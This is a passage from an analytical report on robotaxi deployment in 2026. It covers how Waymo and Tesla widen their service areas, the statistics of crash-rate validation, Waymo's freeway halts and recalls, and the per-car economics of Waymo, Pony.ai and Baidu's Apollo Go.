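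The record therefore weighs heavily against the strong claim that a system trained on enough data can be switched on everywhere at once. Tesla has more driving data than any rival, a business built on that claim, and friendly regulators in its home state, but it still launches its service one area at a time.

A learned system without detailed maps may still need *less* work in each new place. Tesla went from three Texas cities in early June to eight cities in two states by 19 November, a gain of five, while Waymo opened to its first riders in four more cities. But Tesla launched with very few cars. In August the tracker found three in Tampa, two in Orlando and one in Miami. A company can open in a city with one car, whatever its software is like. Better evidence would be Tesla filling those areas with cars and adding highways sooner after launch than Waymo does, with a comparable crash rate.

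It is also unclear how geofences will affect private cars. A car that could drive unsupervised only on one state's highways and main roads would fall far short of working "anywhere", but it could be worth more to a commuter than any robotaxi. The first privately owned Cybercabs should provide some early evidence, because their owners will find out whether the cars will take them outside the Austin service area.

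## How a service area is widened, and what stops it

Tesla trains its software on drives from across the country but opens its robotaxi service one area at a time. Waymo also expands in stages, and has published much more about how it decides when a new place is ready. Its launches have become far quicker since Phoenix. The problems that held it back in 2026 came mostly from rare conditions, such as closed freeway lanes and flooded roads, and the most serious ones occurred in the Bay Area, where it has driven for years.

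### From the first map to the launch decision

Waymo first has people drive its cars along the streets of the planned area while lidar and cameras record the surroundings. It then turns the recordings into a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. In August 2026 the company announced that it would start the same way in Germany, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

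The software then drives with a specialist at the wheel, and Waymo compares the results with those from cities where it already operates. A fair comparison has to include the crashes that the specialist prevented. Waymo estimates these by simulating what would have happened if the specialist had not taken over, a method it described in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). In 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, the simulations added 29 contacts to the 18 that occurred, so leaving them out would have made the software look more than twice as good as it was. The simulated total is an estimate, because real road users may react differently from simulated ones.

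Ordinary driving produces few dangerous moments, so Waymo simulates more of them. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers assemble scenarios for a particular ODD. In each scenario, another road user does something that calls for an urgent reaction. The engineers run the new software through each one, estimate the risk of a collision and of serious injury, and add up the results. The software has to match a model of an unimpaired human driver who is looking at the danger, a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo can also limit the scope or scale of a launch based on the results. But engineers build the scenarios from crash data, test drives and their own knowledge, so a situation missing from all of these sources goes untested.

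Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether to launch. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes them and the process for approving a deployment. "Absence of unreasonable risk" means that the remaining risk is acceptably low, which allows for some crashes. An earlier account (Waymo, 2023) divides the hazards into those of the system's architecture, its behaviour on the road and the running of the service. When it published the criteria, Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to make the launch decision. The company is therefore applying its own standard, although a regulator can still refuse a permit.

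Approval is also provisional. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company keeps checking whether the cars perform as well as the review assumed after a launch. Waymo also repeats some of the earlier stages for a new vehicle. In July 2026, it already had driverless cars in more than ten cities, but it was starting to test the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

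The amount of work depends on how different the new conditions are. When Waymo added La Jolla to its San Diego area in October, the streets were new, but the speeds, signals and weather were familiar. Freeways needed far more preparation, even in cities that Waymo knew well. Its employees began taking driverless freeway trips in Phoenix in January 2024, but the public had to wait until November 2025.

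### Have launches become faster?

The table shows when each city passed the main stages. Dates before 2026 come from Waymo's announcements at the time, and some are accurate only to the season. The first column leaves out much earlier visits, such as Google's tests in San Francisco and Austin.

| City | Mapping or testing with drivers | First driverless driving | First public driverless rides | Open service |
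| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 2016 | October 2017 | Late 2019 | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | Early 2021 | March 2022 | By 2023 (paid from August 2023) | June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | Early 2023 | October 2023 | November 2024 |
| Austin | 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | March 2025, through Uber |
| Atlanta | 2024 | First half of 2025 | June 2025 | June 2025, through Uber |
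| Miami | Early 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | Probably by September 2026 |
| Dallas and Houston | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| San Antonio | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| Orlando | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | February 2026 | Probably by September 2026 |
| Nashville | 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| San Diego | Early 2025 | July or August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
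| Tampa | Late 2025 | July or August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Denver | September 2025 | July or August 2026 | September 2026 | Not by late October |
| Las Vegas | Early 2025 | July or August 2026 | September or October 2026 | Not by late October |

Waymo took more than three years to go from its first tests to its first public riders in Phoenix, and about a year or less in Dallas, Tampa and Denver. Nearly all of the time saved recently has come from the stage after the specialist leaves the car and before the public can ride. That stage lasted about two years in Phoenix, a year in Austin, two months in Miami and less than eight weeks in Denver.

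Testing with a specialist has not clearly become shorter. It took less than half a year in Los Angeles but about ten months in Denver. Some cities also wait for reasons that have little to do with driving. San Diego took about 18 months to go from the first tests to driverless driving, and the state gave final approval for passengers only in August 2026 (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*). Public riders took their first trips less than two weeks after that report.

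The shorter driverless stage could mean that Waymo has good reason to rely on its record in other cities, or that it has become willing to launch with less local evidence. A few weeks of local driving can prove little.

### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose some kind of crash happens at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance that a fleet drives *n* miles without one is e^(−λ*n*). If a fleet has done so, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make that chance less than 5%. Setting e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05 gives the highest rate not ruled out, λ = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or almost exactly 3/*n*. A fleet with no such crashes in a million miles could therefore have a true rate of up to three per million miles.

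American traffic has about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to push the upper bound on its death rate below that, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph 12 and a half years. Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in 16 months at the 4 million miles a week it drove in June 2026. Newer work on validation, such as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), still cites the RAND paper.

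Waymo's safety data already cover 271 million miles, but people have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in San Francisco in which a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped traffic. If every death counts, regardless of fault, one death raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n* and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Two deaths raise the distance to about 580 million miles.

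No operator could drive that far in each new city before letting passengers in, so injury crashes are a more practical measure. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. By this measure, a regulator would learn very little from California's minimum of 50,000 driverless test miles. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, and a fleet that did so could still have a true rate of 60 per million miles, 16 times the human rate.

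Denver's employees-only stage could not have proved much more. If 50 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week for eight weeks, probably a generous estimate for a test fleet, they covered 400,000 miles. Even if they had no injury crashes, the upper bound on their injury crash rate would be 7.5 per million miles, twice the human rate. To show that it is safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 2 million miles with no more than two injury crashes, which would take 50 cars about 40 weeks. So Waymo must have relied heavily on simulation and on its record elsewhere when it opened in Denver.

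The 3/*n* rule also assumes that crashes are independent, but cars that share software can all make the same mistake. In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymos hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. When mistakes cluster like this, a clean record is weaker evidence than the rule implies.

### Why miles elsewhere only partly count

A fleet's crash rate is an average over all the conditions it drives in, so it can hide a serious weakness in a rare one. Suppose that cars are 50 times as dangerous as usual in a condition that makes up 0.1% of their miles. Their overall crash rate rises by only 5%, and nobody is likely to notice. If the company then opens in a city where the same condition makes up 5% of the miles, the rate there will be about three and a half times the usual one. (The figures are made up.)

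*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a driving model that was trained only on recordings from Boston and then tested on recordings from three districts of Singapore. The average error in its planned path rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres, and the share of plans that would have caused a collision rose from 0.01% to between 0.1% and 0.5%. Letting the model adjust itself during the test closed only 10% to 36% of the gap in path error. The test was harsh, because Singapore drives on the left and the model had far less training data than a commercial system, but the results still suggest that companies would take a risk by skipping local preparation.

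Insurers' standard way to decide how far to trust a city's own record is to give it a weight of *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *K*), where *n* is the distance driven there, and give the remaining weight to the average of all cities. *K* is large if the local figures are noisy, and small if cities differ a lot. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The published weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, gets a weight of 0.46, and Austin, with 7 million, gets 0.12.

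Experience elsewhere is valuable, especially for a new city, but cities should not all be treated as the same. When Jang left out one city at a time and tried to predict its crashes, a model with a single rate for every city did much worse than models that let the rates differ. The reported crash rates, which include minor contacts, ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. That gap is probably exaggerated, because Jang divided Waymo's recent mileage between the cities according to their shares of all its driving to date, which gives too few miles to a newer market like Austin.

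Predicted crash rates for cities without any local driving are very uncertain. For Denver, the 95% range runs from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, a 19-fold spread. The spread is 58-fold for Boston and about 250-fold for Miami. Denver has the narrowest range because its streets resemble those of Austin and Phoenix, but the measure of similarity covers only road layout, population, land use and past crashes, not snow. The middle estimates for these cities, around one crash per million miles, also look too low, since even Phoenix had almost three.

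### Two freeway halts in one year

Freeways were the most important new driving condition Waymo added, but it had to withdraw from them twice in 2026. It had begun offering freeway trips to selected riders in November 2025, including in a Bay Area territory of more than 260 square miles, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

On 18 May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones, and the company suspended freeway trips in all its markets that month. In June it filed a recall of nearly 4,000 cars, in which it described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A software update improved how the cars recognise such zones and plan routes, according to Newsradio WOOD 1300's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

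Waymo resumed freeway trips in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, and riders had to use the app to register their interest (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Waymo said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the return included "areas with construction". So it was relying on the new software to handle work zones rather than keeping its cars away from them.

The fix lasted just over three months. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 that were holding back the vehicles behind them, a manoeuvre called a "traffic break". An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

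California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV's spokesman told KQED that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing there with specialists at the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The halt was still in force on 20 November, with no end date. California approved an ODD in 2025 that covered every type of road, so for now the permit allows less than it did a year ago.

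Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said those in work zones had caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV called them "recurring". Both descriptions can be fair. Waymo told Fox Business in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). If the software made a mistake on only one pass in 100,000 (an invented rate), the fleet would still make one every ten days. The state will want a low rate per pass, but the number of workers in danger depends on the total number of mistakes, which rises as Waymo adds cars.

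The first halt seems to have reduced Waymo's ridership. Hubbard calculates that its Californian rides fell from their April peak to 315,000 a week in June and about 288,000 a week in July and August. They then rose to a record in September. Summer demand may also have been weak, so the halt may explain only part of the fall. The November halt should be a better test because it began at a different time of year.

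### Recalls for flooded roads and school buses

A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, so the cars can stay on the road. The table lists Waymo's recalls since 2025.

| Recall | Cars | Fault | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Over 1,200 | Minor crashes with gates, chains and similar obstacles | The federal regulator closed its investigation in July 2025 |
| December 2025 | Over 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses | Austin's school district reported more cases after the update |
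| May 2026 | Almost 4,000 | Driving onto flooded roads | Floods stranded cars in the Bay Area in November |
| June 2026 | Almost 4,000 | Entering closed freeway work zones | Three cars did so again on 5 November |

In each of the last three cases, the problem came back in some form. Software recalls reach the whole fleet quickly, an advantage over human drivers, who each have to learn separately. But the update may correct only the version of the problem that engineers have already seen.

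The flood recall followed two incidents in the South. In April 2026 a car drove onto a submerged road in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. In May another got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo paused service after flash floods in Texas, Tennessee and Georgia, as Miami Herald (2026) reported, and later resumed it in all three states. When heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets in mid-November, one car stopped in the middle of a flooded road and another was stuck at an intersection, according to Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. Waymo paused service there until conditions improved.

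Floodwater is difficult for robotaxis because its surface hides its depth. A local driver may remember which underpass floods, and a company can add this to its map, but the first bad storm in a new city will still flood places that nobody has marked. Pausing the service when a flood warning arrives protects passengers but doesn't improve the driving, and it leaves people without the cars when walking and cycling are at their worst.

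Waymo's cars also had trouble with school buses. When a bus stops and flashes its red lights, drivers in both directions on an undivided road must stop. Austin's school district counted 19 occasions in the autumn of 2025 when a Waymo illegally passed one of its buses, including several after the company had begun to update the software. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. By January 2026 the count was above 20, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, opened an inquiry, but the Austin service kept running throughout.

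None of these violations would count in Waymo's crash statistics unless the car hit somebody. The same is true of driving into an empty part of a work zone or a flooded street. A company's cars can therefore have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still make mistakes that few human drivers would make. Regulators have reason to look at both crashes and mistakes, because cars may repeat a dangerous mistake for millions of miles before anyone is injured.

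### Power cuts

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's service as a whole failed when too many cars sent remote staff requests for confirmation at once. Waymo resumed service the next day. It said it would revise its emergency procedures and give the cars information about outages, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with less hesitation.

The delay depends on the number of cars. If 20 cars each need a minute of help during an outage, a few staff can deal with them in several minutes. If 1,000 cars do, the same staff need hours, and the waiting cars block streets that fire engines need. An operator therefore needs to repeat part of its validation when it adds cars to a familiar area, even if the map and software haven't changed.

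### Winter driving

Snow lengthens a car's braking distance as well as obscuring its view. That distance is *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is the car's speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. At 30 mph, with typical values of μ, a car needs about 43 feet to stop on dry asphalt, 150 feet on packed snow and 300 feet on ice. Software that has learned on dry roads when to brake would brake far too late on snow or ice, unless it can estimate the grip and slow down in advance.

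Snow also covers lane markings, and ploughs leave banks that make the street narrower than it is on the map. Falling flakes reflect the lidar's laser pulses, and ice can build up on the sensors. Waymo has tested for these conditions with people at the wheel in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. In its February 2026 announcement, Waymo said that its technology handles "freezing temperatures", but a cold, dry road is much easier to drive on than a snowy one.

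Denver is the first city where Waymo's riders will find out how well that preparation worked. The service was still running on city streets there on 20 November. One winter will not be enough to measure its safety on snow, however. The fleet would need about 800,000 miles on snowy roads without an injury crash to show that it is no worse than the average human driver in all weathers. If 50 cars kept driving on 30 snowy days, at 150 miles a day each, they would cover only 225,000. (The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since people also crash more often on snow.)

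The winter will show sooner how often Waymo takes its cars off the road. If it did so on all 30 of those days, the service would still run on 92% of days in the year. An occasional rider could accept that, but somebody who had given up a car would need another way to get to work on those days. March is usually Denver's snowiest month, so even this simpler measure will not be complete until spring.

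## Whether a robotaxi earns more than it costs

A robotaxi's unit economics, meaning what one car earns and costs before company-wide spending such as research, depend heavily on how much of the day it carries passengers. A Denver robotaxi that sits out a snowstorm earns nothing that day, but it still loses value, and Waymo still pays for its insurance and parking. Waymo's cars in California probably earn more than they cost to run, although the company publishes too little for outsiders to be sure. Pony.ai says its cars cover their costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Both companies still lose large sums overall.

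### One car's day in California

Hubbard reports that Waymo gave 4.08 million rides and drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026. It had roughly 2,150 cars in the state in September, which gives an estimated 21 rides and 168 miles per car per day over the quarter. The estimate could be too high, because the September count is probably a minimum, or too low, because the fleet was growing over the summer.

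At an assumed $20 a ride, 21 rides bring in $420 a day. Waymo does not publish the costs to subtract from this revenue, so the table uses invented but plausible figures, chosen to total a round $1.00 per mile driven.

| Cost | Assumption | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depreciation | $110,000 car, worth nothing after five years | $60 |
| Energy | 0.4 kWh a mile at $0.25 per kWh | $17 |
| Cleaning and charging | One hour of work at $25 | $25 |
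| Maintenance and tyres | $0.12 a mile | $20 |
| Insurance | $5,500 a year | $15 |
| Depot space | $450 a month | $15 |
| Remote assistance | One person on duty per 45 cars, at $30 an hour | $16 |
| Total | | $168 |

On these figures, the car earns $252 a day more than it costs, before discounts, card fees and airport charges. If every cost doubled, it would still earn $84 a day more than it cost. The car would lose money only if costs rose above $2.50 per mile driven, so it seems likely that Waymo's Californian cars pay for themselves.

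About $115 of the daily cost is nearly the same whether or not the car drives. The other $53, for energy, maintenance and remote assistance, rises with distance and averages roughly $0.32 a mile, or $2.50 a ride. A car that charges $20 a ride therefore breaks even at about seven rides a day, a third of the number Waymo's cars in California complete, but its margin shrinks quickly in a city with few riders.

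### What empty miles do to the cost of a ride

A robotaxi operator pays for every mile a car drives but collects fares only for miles with a passenger aboard. If a car drives *m* miles at a cost of *c* each, and a passenger is aboard for a share *u* of those miles, the total cost is *cm* and the number of paid miles is *um*, so the cost per paid mile is *c*/*u*.

In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, so *u*, the share of miles with a rider, was 0.521. At $1.00 per mile driven, a paid mile cost $1.92. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the car drove nearly 8.2 miles for each one, so a ride cost about $8 to provide.

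The empty share had been falling for most of the past three years. The two earliest figures in the table come from The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*. The last column applies the same $1.00 to every period.

| Period | Miles without a rider | Cost of a paid mile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 51.5% | $2.06 |
| September 2025 | 44.3% | $1.80 |
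| April to June 2026 | 41.1% | $1.70 |
| July to September 2026 | 47.9% | $1.92 |

Between the last two periods, Waymo's mileage in the state rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%. About 85% of the added miles were empty. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new territory, or that it may have spread its cars less efficiently while freeway service was only partly back. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but Waymo had more cars and fewer riders in July and August than in the spring, which fits the first one well.

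The formula makes the increase look somewhat worse for Waymo than it was. It holds *c* constant, but a car that drives further spreads its depreciation and insurance over more miles, so *c* falls. If an extra mile costs $0.32, the additional empty miles cost Waymo only about $1.4 million over the quarter. (They also add to traffic, but other road users bear most of that cost.)

Charging causes some of the empty driving. Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao (2026), in *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, note that Waymo has relied mainly on a single depot in the south-east of San Francisco. A Jaguar with a range of about 250 miles can drain its battery in around six hours of continuous driving at city speeds, and then needs about an hour at a fast charger to reach 80%. The average Californian car drives well under 250 miles a day, so one charge may be enough. A busier car may have to leave for the depot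 when people want a ride home.

Their mathematical model determines whether each empty car should wait, move to a busier district or go and charge. Under the best policy, a car returns to the depot when its battery falls below a threshold that varies by location. In a simulation calibrated on New York taxi trips, this policy raised profit by at least 10.5% compared with one that ignored battery levels when moving cars around. Simple rules achieved more than 80% of that gain. Better scheduling and more depots could therefore remove some of Waymo's empty miles, but the cars will always have to drive empty to the next passenger.

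### Remote assistance

Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 4 times per 100 rides, up from about 3.3 in the second. The rate per mile stayed the same, so the software had not become worse. Cars can need help with a blocked lane or a confusing set of cones even when they are empty, so help per ride rises when they drive more empty miles.

The help takes little time. Each car needed it about 0.8 times a day. If an average request took three minutes (an invented figure), that was less than two and a half minutes a day per car. One person always on duty for every 45 cars would have 32 minutes a day for each. Most of the expense therefore comes from having people ready, and an operator needs enough of them for its busiest hour, such as during San Francisco's power cut.

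Companies usually describe their staffing as the number of cars per remote worker. Some of the figures below are reported and others are targets, and the companies may not count the same jobs.

| Operator | Cars per remote worker | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | About 43 | Reported to a US senator in February 2026: about 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars |
| Pony.ai | About 20 | Reported for Guangzhou in late 2025 |
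| Pony.ai | 30 | Target for the end of 2025; by September 2026 the company said its technology allowed it |
| Neolix (delivery vans) | About 50 | Reported in September 2026 |
| Neolix (delivery vans) | Over 100 | Long-term aim |

*特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), a long report on the industry's running costs from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the figures for Neolix and the figure of 20 for Pony.ai. A claim that the technology allows 30 cars per person does not mean that 30 is the normal staffing. Even so, moving from 20 to 30 would save much less than moving from 3 to 20. If a worker costs $720 for a full day of shifts, the labor cost per car is $240 with three cars per worker, $36 with 20 and $24 with 30.

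Robotaxis still need people to charge, clean and inspect them. Pony.ai told 虎嗅网 that one worker can do all this for dozens of cars an hour, which leaves at most about two and a half minutes per car. That may be enough for a quick check, but it seems too short to clean a car. Neolix, which runs about 27,000 vans, says that charging, repairs and safety management became much more work once its fleet reached the tens of thousands. Robotaxi fleets in a single city are still far smaller, so their operators have not yet tested these labour savings at that scale.

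### What the cars cost

Waymo has not published the price of its Jaguar I-PACE or of the Ojai, a roomier vehicle made by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr that Waymo is adding to its fleet. The best evidence is from 2021, when John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told a German magazine that a Jaguar with all its equipment cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class. The S-Class started at about $110,000 in the United States. Waymo's rivals give more precise figures, though some of these are for vehicles they have not yet built.

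| Vehicle | Reported cost | Target or estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's Jaguar | No more than a mid-range S-Class (2021) | – |
| Waymo's Ojai | – | Cheaper equipment than the Jaguar's |
| Tesla's Cybercab | Under $30,000 to make, according to Tesla; on sale for $29,990 | Running cost of $0.20 a mile |
| Baidu's fifth-generation car | 480,000 yuan (about $72,000) | – |
| Baidu's sixth-generation RT6 | Under $30,000, or 204,600 yuan | – |
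| Baidu's seventh-generation car | – | 180,000 yuan (about $27,000), a brokerage's estimate |
| Pony.ai's 2027 model | – | Under 230,000 yuan (about $34,000) |

The RT6's price in yuan converts to slightly more than $30,000 at the September 2026 exchange rate and to less than $30,000 at the rate a year earlier, so the yuan and dollar figures probably agree.

Tesla's running-cost target of $0.20 a mile deserves more caution than its price. According to 虎嗅网, the target covers electricity, depreciation, insurance and repairs; its list doesn't mention cleaning, depots or remote staff. A $30,000 car that lasts 300,000 miles loses $0.10 a mile in value, so electricity, insurance and repairs together could cost no more than another $0.10. That might be possible for a small, light car. AutocarMax gives the target as a range that starts at $0.10, and a Cybercab could meet the lower end only if it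 lasted much longer than 300,000 miles. With California's share of empty miles, $0.20 per mile driven becomes $0.38 per paid mile.

A cheaper car matters less at American fares than at Chinese ones. If Waymo paid $30,000 per car instead of $110,000, depreciation would fall by about $44 a day, or roughly $2 a ride. Waymo can do without that saving because each car takes in $420 a day. In Guangzhou, a Pony.ai car earned almost exactly $44 (about 295 yuan) a day in November 2025, so a robotaxi as expensive as Waymo's could not have paid for itself there.

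### Robotaxi fares compared with Uber's and Lyft's

The most detailed comparisons of American fares come from two studies of the San Francisco area by Obi, an app that collects price quotes from ride-hailing companies.

| Average quote | Spring 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

Waymo's price premium over Uber fell from 31% to 13% in well under a year, mostly because Uber's prices rose. Its premium over Lyft fell from 41% to 27%. Walker's September 2026 estimate that prices are roughly equal fits this trend. Passengers who tip human drivers may pay no more for a Waymo.

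Other operators' fares differ from Waymo's. In August, Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) warned that a Zoox ride could cost more than an Uber. 虎嗅网 quotes estimates from Tesla's app and its users that put Cybercab fares in Austin in September at about $1.50 to $2 a mile for trips of 3 to 8 miles. At that rate, a five-mile trip would cost $7.50 to $10. Tesla may be pricing to attract riders, as Uber and Lyft once did, so its fares are weak evidence of its costs.

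Waymo can charge more than a taxi with a driver partly because some people prefer to ride alone, and partly because it has too few cars to meet demand. It therefore has no reason to cut its fares, and it may also need high fares for now. In the example above, the car needs seven rides a day to break even at a $20 fare and about 15 at $10. At $6, the fare at which ride-hailing might reach a tenth of American trips, it would need 33 rides a day, 50% more than Waymo's cars now provide.

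The price of the car does matter at a $6 fare. If the car cost $30,000 instead of $110,000 and every other assumption stayed the same, it would break even at about 20 rides a day. Waymo's cars in California already provide that many, but at more than three times the fare. Low fares therefore almost require a cheap car, even though an expensive one can make money from today's riders.

### A brokerage's estimate for Apollo Go

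Fares in China are already low, which leaves a much smaller margin for error. The Chinese brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan has estimated what three generations of Baidu's Apollo Go cars earn and cost per day. AutocarMax reports the brokerage's figures, all in yuan.

| Generation | Price of the car | Daily revenue | Daily cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth | 480,000 | 240 | 575 | Loss of 335 |
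| Sixth | 200,000 | 288 | 294 | Loss of 6 |
| Seventh | 180,000 | 320 | 254 | Profit of 66 |

Most of the improvement between the fifth and sixth generations comes from lower costs. Labour falls from 230 yuan a day to 77, and depreciation and maintenance together fall from 255 to 127. Energy stays at 90. The new labour figure is almost a third of the old one, so the brokerage probably assumed that one person looks after three cars instead of one.

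Becoming profitable depends much more on fares. The brokerage's revenue figures all imply about 160 paid kilometres a day, but the fare rises from 1.5 yuan per kilometre to 1.8 and then to 2. The seventh-generation car would make a profit of 34 yuan a day at a fare of 1.8, but would lose 14 yuan a day at 1.5. In this model the car becomes profitable while its fare rises by a third, whereas supporters of robotaxis expect fares to fall as the technology improves.

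Baidu gave the price of the sixth-generation car in an earnings call early in 2026, according to 虎嗅网, but the table's revenue and labour figures are a brokerage's estimates. AutocarMax describes the fifth generation as the main one in service, while 虎嗅网 reports that Baidu is now deploying the sixth. The middle row, which is close to break-even, is probably the better guide to Apollo Go's newer cars.

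AutocarMax also makes the saving from removing the driver look larger than its sources justify. It compares a cost of 1.4 yuan per kilometre for a human-driven electric car with 0.8 for a robotaxi, which saves 60,000 yuan a year if the car drives 100,000 kilometres. But 0.8 is the level analysts think costs might eventually reach. They estimate 1.13 for a car without a safety operator, which reduces the saving to 27,000 yuan.

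### Pony.ai's break-even claims

Pony.ai has gone further than Baidu's analysts and claimed that its own cars break even, first for its seventh-generation cars in Guangzhou in November 2025 and then for Shenzhen in March 2026.

| | Guangzhou | Shenzhen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | Two weeks to 23 November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Net revenue per car per day | 299 yuan | 338 yuan |
| Orders per car per day | 23 | 23 |
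| Net revenue per order | 13.0 yuan | 14.7 yuan |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. Shenzhen's cars had the same number of orders but earned more because each ride brought in more money. The company's own announcement, *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, gives the average of 23 orders a day. AutocarMax reports 25 for Shenzhen, but that figure is from Pony.ai's record day, so it overstates how busy the cars normally are.

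Pony.ai's chief financial officer, Leo Wang, explained the calculation to analysts in the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). Net revenue is what riders pay after discounts and refunds. The costs are depreciation over six years, charging, remote assistance, ground staff, maintenance, insurance, parking and data. These are sensible costs to count for one car, and they cover nearly every line in the Californian example. They leave out research, head-office staff, interest and the cost of launching in a city.

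Wang did not give an amount for each cost, but published figures allow a rough check. A car that costs 230,000 yuan, Pony.ai's upper limit for its 2027 model, loses 105 yuan of value a day over six years. Suppose energy costs 90 yuan a day, as Shenwan Hongyuan estimates, and a remote worker costs 230 yuan a day and looks after 20 cars, or about 12 yuan per car. In Guangzhou, that would leave 92 yuan a day per car for ground staff, maintenance, insurance, parking and data. That budget is tight but believable. It would be tighter for the 2025 cars, which probably cost more than the 2027 target.

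Two assumptions matter a great deal: the car's six-year life and the level of staffing. If hard use wears the car out in four years, depreciation rises by 53 yuan a day and takes more than half of the remaining budget. AutocarMax says that Chinese policy requires at least one remote safety operator for every three cars, and calls this the industry's main bottleneck. At that ratio, labour would cost 77 yuan instead of 12, leaving only 27 yuan for everything else. Either the cities concerned allow fewer staff, or Pony.ai counts its "remote assistants" separately from the safety operators in the rule, and the claim depends on which is true.

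The periods are also short. *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025), the results release that carried the Guangzhou claim, bases that claim on two weeks of data, according to a footnote. Those weeks came soon after the cars entered commercial service there, and new services attract curious riders. February is unusual in Shenzhen because many people, including taxi drivers, leave for the lunar new year. A full year of data from both cities would be much better evidence.

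Pony.ai's latest accounts are not detailed enough to test the claim. Its results for July to September 2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), report robotaxi revenue of 119 million yuan. If each of the 2,768 cars it had at the end of September had earned 338 yuan a day throughout the quarter, fares would have come to 86 million yuan. But the 119 million also includes sales of cars to partners who run them as robotaxis, and the company does not say how much came from passengers.

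Pony.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, is weak evidence against a large improvement in robotaxi profitability. In 2025 the company said that robotaxis had a higher margin than its other businesses. Robotaxis have since grown from 26% to 40% of its revenue, yet its overall margin slipped from 18.4% to 17.8%. Low profits on the cars it sells could explain the drop, so the taxi rides themselves may still have become more profitable.

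Pony.ai's insurance premium per car dropped by 19% when it renewed its policy. It now pays about 40% of what insurers charge for a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk, so a lower premium is more persuasive evidence of safety than a company's own description.

### Why the companies still lose money

To make a profit, a robotaxi company needs each car to earn more than it costs, and enough cars for the surpluses to cover research, head office and new cities. Adding cars that only break even does not help cover those other costs.

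Pony.ai's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how far it has to go.

| July to September 2026 | Millions of US dollars |
| --- | --- |
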